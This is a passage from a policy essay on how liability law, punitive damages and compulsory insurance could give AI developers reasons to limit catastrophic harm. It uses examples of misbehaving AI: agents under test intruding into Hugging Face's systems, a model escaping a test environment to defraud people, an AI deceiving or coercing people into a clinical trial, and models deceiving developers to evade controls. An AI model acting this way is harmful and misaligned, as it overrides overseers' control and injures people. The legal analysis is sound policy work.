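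The ceiling mattered more for severity. Suppose the same defect in a medical AI system injured 1,000 people in Germany, each of whom suffered 200,000 euros of harm. Under a ceiling of 85 million euros, the manufacturer would owe less than half of the 200 million total. Reducing each person's injury by a quarter would save the manufacturer nothing, because the new total of 150 million would still exceed the ceiling. Without the ceiling, the same reduction would save it 50 million.

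The directive's graded liability covers death, personal injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses or damage to property that people use exclusively for work. An attack that shut down a payment network might therefore cause billions of euros in losses that the directive does not cover.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. No deaths or injuries are known, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion.

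An accident of that size would fall below the harm threshold in both SB 3444 and the model bill, unless a court considered Hugging Face critical infrastructure. OpenAI's liability would depend on ordinary law. Hugging Face would probably have to show that OpenAI had not taken reasonable care to contain or monitor its agents, and a court might refuse to compensate some purely financial losses. In California, OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that the agents acted on their own, because AB 316 bars that defence for defendants that developed or used an AI system (California Legislature, 2025). OpenAI could still dispute causation and foreseeability.

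Ball's safe harbour would not help OpenAI either, because it covers only misuse by customers. Ball writes that few would dispute that the company should face liability in a similar case, where a model escapes from OpenAI's secure testing environment and defrauds people online.

The state disclosure laws might not treat the intrusion as a critical safety incident. Illinois's definition covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Illinois's law was not yet in force, but California's similar law was. California could have sought up to $1 million per violation if OpenAI had broken its own published framework.

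The EU directive would probably not apply, because a model still under internal testing is not on the market and Hugging Face's property is largely for business use.

Suppose a similar group of agents had gone on to do $1.2 billion of damage to other companies' systems. Under the model bill, OpenAI would owe the full amount even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Under SB 3444, the damage would probably be a critical harm, since the agents acted without meaningful human intervention and a person who did the same would have committed a crime. OpenAI would then owe nothing if it had been negligent but not reckless and had met the publication conditions. Those conditions refer to a model's release, however, so it is unclear how a developer could meet them for a new model it had not yet released. The maximum penalty for each violation of California's disclosure law would still be $1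 million.

If OpenAI's staff had stopped the agents when the damage reached $900 million, they would have prevented $300 million of harm. Stopping them then would have saved OpenAI $1.2 billion under the model bill, if the company had been careful. Under SB 3444, it would have cost OpenAI $900 million if the company had been negligent and the shield applied.

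## Making AI developers' liability grow with the danger

If a $100 billion disaster would bankrupt a developer, a $400 billion disaster would cost it no more, even under strict liability, so its marginal liability for the largest disasters is zero. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible.

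In an online debate over SB 1047, one participant imagined a developer with $5 billion. The developer could pay for a disaster that did $1 billion of damage, so liability would give it adequate reason to prevent one, but it could not pay for a disaster that did $400 billion. The participant concluded that liability for disasters above the bill's $500 million threshold would make developers careful enough only if several disasters they could pay for were likely to happen well before one they could not.

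Liability for smaller disasters can lead a developer to guard against larger ones when the same safeguard makes both less likely. Suppose a developer can pay at most $5 billion in damages, and a $400 billion disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. A safeguard costing $50 million a year would halve the chance of disasters of both sizes. Halving the chance of the larger one prevents $200 million of expected harm a year but saves the developer only $2.5 million. If a $1 billion disaster also has a 10% yearly chance, the safeguard saves the developer another $50 million a year, which makes it worth buying. But a measure that only shrank the larger disaster from $400 billion to $100 billion would save the developer nothing, however many smaller disasters came first, because the damages would still exceed what it could pay.

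### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil proposes charging developers for the larger risk when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system would behave, but could not have been sure that a failure would be this mild. Weil would have the court add punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe that the developer took by training and releasing the system.

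He sets out the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The jury first estimates N, the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, using what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the model. It then divides N among the people whom the model injured in ways the developer can pay for. A plaintiff with compensatory damages of C_P receives punitive damages of

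S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

C_T is the total payable harm expected from the model. E_P measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions halved the expected injury, E_P would be 1 if they also halved the catastrophic risk and 0.2 if they reduced it by only 10%. E_A is the average of E_P across all the payable harm.

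Suppose a developer with $50 billion releases a model that has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, so N is $100 million. The model is also likely to do $50 million of payable harm, spread over many cases. Agents that deceive people account for $10 million of this, and ordinary mistakes account for the other $40 million. Preventing deception would reduce the catastrophic risk much more than preventing ordinary mistakes would. The average elasticity is 0.2.

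| Kind of payable harm | Expected harm | Elasticity | Punitive damages per dollar of harm | Expected punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception by agents | $10 million | 0.8 | $8.00 | $80 million |
| Ordinary mistakes | $40 million | 0.05 | $0.50 | $20 million |

Someone who lost $100,000 to a deceptive agent would receive $800,000 in punitive damages, while someone who lost the same amount to an ordinary mistake would receive $50,000. Across all cases, the developer expects to pay $100 million in punitive damages, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe. Without punitive damages, the catastrophe would add only $500,000 to the developer's expected costs, because it can lose at most $50 billion.

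The proposal also restores the incentive to make a catastrophe smaller. Suppose the developer could spend $20 million to restrict the systems its agents can reach, which would limit the catastrophe to $5 trillion. Under ordinary damages, the developer would save nothing by doing this, since it would go bankrupt either way. Under Weil's formula, N would fall from $100 million to $50 million, saving the developer $50 million.

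The developer gets this saving only if the jury knows about the restriction and lowers its estimate. Ordinary strict liability rewards even precautions that no court can observe, but a court cannot measure the harm from a catastrophe that has not happened. If staff practised shutting the agents down quickly but the developer could not prove it, N would stay the same and the developer would save nothing on punitive damages.

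The court also needs a line between payable and unpayable harm. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil says that insurance policies tend to cover no more than around $10 billion, though his article used a line of $1 trillion. He would start low and raise the line for a developer that showed it could buy more insurance. Starting low seems wise, because if the line were $1 trillion and the developer could pay only $50 billion, it would gain nothing by reducing a $900 billion disaster to $100 billion.

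### Estimating the risk

Nobody can measure N directly. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, then test whether it could carry out each one and how likely it would be to do so. The total would be a minimum, because the evaluators might miss some possibilities. The accident could help them choose which possibilities to examine, but it should not raise their estimates, since the developer did not know about it when making its decisions.

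These estimates could determine most of the award. In the interview, Weil imagines a system that has one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people, and one in a million of wiping out humanity. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure that American regulators use, the expected harm is $1 billion for the first risk and $80 billion for the second, counting only people alive today. If the chance of extinction were one in ten million instead, the second figure would fall to $8 billion. Few experts could say with confidence which of those two probabilities of extinction is closer to the truth.

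Weil replies that juries need only get the number roughly right on average, because a developer responds to what it expects to pay. That works only if the developer can pay the high awards as well as the low ones. Suppose half of juries would award $8 billion and half $154 billion, for an average of $81 billion. A developer with $50 billion would pay either $8 billion or $50 billion, for an average of $29 billion. Juries' estimates also have to fall when a developer takes precautions, or the developer will pay for the risk without being rewarded for reducing it.

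In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that the calculation is very difficult but says this difficulty is not unique to liability. A regulator deciding which models to restrict would have to judge the same risks. However, a regulator can require a sensible precaution without putting a dollar value on extinction.

### Legal limits

American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution's due process clause limits their ratio to compensatory damages. Weil's formula includes neither restriction. If the clinical trial injured 300 people who each suffered $1 million of harm, punitive damages of $80 billion would be more than 260 times their compensation.

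Weil thinks that state courts can drop the recklessness requirement but probably will not. He notes that Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who are much more prominent, failed to persuade courts that punitive damages should make up for the times a defendant escapes liability. A state legislature could remove the requirement by statute, and Weil thinks this might also ease the constitutional problem by warning developers in advance. He has not dropped the idea, and a notice from Harvard College (2026) for a February talk lists punitive damages for uninsurable risks alongside strict liability and compulsory insurance.

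### Too few warnings

The proposal works only if smaller accidents, with damages that developers could pay, are likely to happen before a catastrophe. A very capable system might behave well until it could do enormous damage, leaving no smaller case for anyone to bring. Weil answers that some systems would show early that they are dangerous, either because they pursue narrow goals without trying to avoid getting caught or because they try to seize control and fail. He adds that the rule could work even if no such case ever reached court, as long as developers expected one. But he concedes that other policies are needed for dangers that give no warning.

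Warnings that are possible but rare are still a problem, because the formula then requires very large punitive damages. Suppose the model in the example has a 1% chance of causing one $100 million accident and would otherwise do no payable harm. Expected payable harm is then $1 million, and the victims of that accident would have to receive $10 billion in punitive damages for the developer to expect to pay $100 million. If the chance were 0.1%, they would have to receive $100 billion, twice what the developer has.

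Weil suggests estimating C_T from the harm that a system has done by the time the developer withdraws it. This shortcut is reasonable when there are many small cases, but not when there may be no cases at all. If there is a 1% chance of a single accident, the shortcut would produce an award of $100 million instead of $10 billion, so the developer would expect to pay only $1 million.

Developers might also prevent the cases that serve as warnings while leaving the danger in place. Suppose a $15 million patch would prevent nine-tenths of the deception cases in the first example but leave the catastrophic risk unchanged. If juries kept awarding $8 in punitive damages per dollar of harm, the patch would save the developer $9 million in compensation and $72 million in punitive damages. If juries applied the formula correctly, they would divide the same N among the remaining cases. The patch would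 then save only $9 million, less than it costs, so the developer would not buy it to reduce damages.

That protection disappears if the developer can prevent every payable case, because it then pays none of the $100 million, although the catastrophe is as likely as before. Weil's rule is graded as long as somebody can sue, but it has a threshold at zero cases. He acknowledges that developers might "iron out" the payable cases without solving the larger problem. Hiding incidents from victims would have the same effect, so mandatory incident reporting is more valuable under this rule than under ordinary liability.

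### Compulsory insurance

An insurer can charge AI developers for risk every year, even before any accident. If it charges less to developers that are likely to do less harm, its premiums act as a form of graded liability. A developer that could not pay for a disaster has little reason to buy this insurance, so the law would have to require it.

Suppose a developer has $1 billion and a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $10 billion of harm. A faster shutdown system would cost $2 million a year and limit the harm to $4 billion. Without insurance, the developer gains nothing by installing the system, because an accident would bankrupt the developer with or without it. If the law requires $10 billion of cover and the premium equals the expected payout, the system lowers the yearly premium from $10 million to $4 million, so the developer buys it. If the law requires only $2 billion of cover, an accident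 would exhaust the policy with or without the system, so the premium is $2 million in both cases. The premium also stays the same if the insurer cannot tell whether the system works.

Both the amount of cover and the insurer's knowledge therefore matter. Insurers already use similar tests of insurability, which *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) traces to Berliner's criteria of 1982. These include a limit on the largest possible loss, a tolerable gap between what the insurer and the customer know, and a workable premium. An AI catastrophe could fail all three.

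In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurance reduces harm even though it protects customers from the cost of their own carelessness. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research. He first asks whether customers would be too careless without insurance, for example because of limited assets, competition or overconfidence, and then whether insurers are likely to correct this. Insurers try hardest when they have a few large policies, specialise in one industry, face little competition and could suffer ruinous losses themselves. Mutual insurers, which their customers own, have the best record.

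The evidence Trout cites from pollution insurance fits this pattern. Insurance for rare, severe accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, appears to have reduced harm, while insurance for frequent, minor pollution sometimes increased it. Trout treats severity and frequency as one dimension, so his framework cannot show whether insurance makes a given accident milder. He does note that theory tends to favour minimum asset requirements when injurers mainly control the probability of an accident, and compulsory insurance when they mainly control its size.

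He concludes that insurance could do a lot of good in frontier AI but will not without government intervention. Existing policies almost always exclude failures of critical infrastructure and nuclear or radiological harm, and they limit each claim to a small amount. Requiring developers to buy about $100 million of general cover would change little. He recommends instead that a few leading developers carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks, from a financially strong insurer. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company.

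Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars of such risk for 6 to 10% of the policy limit each year. A 10% premium would be fair if the insurer expected to pay out the full policy once every ten years. Prices that high mostly reflect uncertainty, and might not fall if a developer made its models safer. Trout expects few insurers to offer cover beyond $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers set up a joint pool if the developers did not.

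Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue from the history of cyber insurance that insurers will struggle to price the risk of each AI company. Trout agrees that this is difficult, but replies that insurers can refuse to cover developers that omit certain precautions and can base prices on the size of the business. Both methods are limited as ways to reduce the severity of harm. A required precaution works like a due care standard, since a developer gains nothing by going beyond it. A price based on size discourages growth but does not reward a developer for building a good shutdown system.

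Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of insurance in total. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, so even the largest policy would barely change what they stand to lose. He expects insurance to help such companies mainly by funding shared safety research and countering overconfidence and the race for customers. He expects it to do more at smaller firms whose assets are too limited to cover the harm they might cause, though he notes that some of these firms' revenues, especially Anthropic's, were growing fast.

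### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power began with the same shortage of insurance. Utilities largely refused to build plants without affordable coverage, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), ordinary insurers now cover roughly the first $500 million of harm from an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap on the industry's liability does not limit the harm an accident can do.

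*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) uses this law as the model for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Because near misses count, the rule works less like a threshold than one based only on the harm done. Liability would be capped and exclusive, so victims could not sue anyone else, and developers would have to insure against it.

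Trout argues that a cap well above a developer's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, is better than letting bankruptcy set the limit. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful rather than just less active. He later estimated that the most any company could insure is $20 billion, a tenth of that amount. Unless the government covered the difference and charged developers for it according to risk, much of the liability under such a cap would not actually fall on them.

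Nuclear insurers have priced their part of the risk well. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of companies, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it rates as less safe. Its ratings correlate with the public regulator's findings. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer to the actual rate.

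This evidence concerns the probability of an accident rather than its size, and the pool's own cover ends at about $500 million. In the next layer, a plant owner pays very little for making an accident worse. If 100 operators shared the cost equally, an extra $1 billion of harm would cost the operator responsible only $10 million. The other 99 would pay the rest, so operators have a reason to watch one another. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants, and it once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by telling the board and the regulator about warnings he had ignored.

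If five AI developers shared such a layer equally, each would pay 20 cents of every extra dollar, which would give it a much stronger incentive to limit the harm. But each would also need $2.6 billion to cover its share of a $13 billion layer. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises the further difficulty that insurers and developers may disagree about what counts as an AI incident and how much cover incidents of different severity need.

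### Charging for the risk directly

Trout proposes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that the government insure risks that no private insurer will take and charge developers according to risk. The government would return the money to the industry to fund research on reducing those risks. Trout prefers this to Weil's proposal for punitive damages, partly because accidents that correlate with uninsurable risks may be hard to find. He also expects it to lead to less litigation and give developers clearer signals about which risks they must reduce.

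In the earlier example, the government would charge the developer a $100 million fee for a one in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Restricting what the agents can reach would lower the fee to $50 million, as under Weil's formula. Preventing every payable accident would lower it only if the catastrophe also became less likely. The fee therefore avoids the threshold at zero cases, and a developer pays it even if no accident comes first as a warning. But the government has to estimate the risk of every frontier model before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury in Weil's system has at least one accident to learn from.
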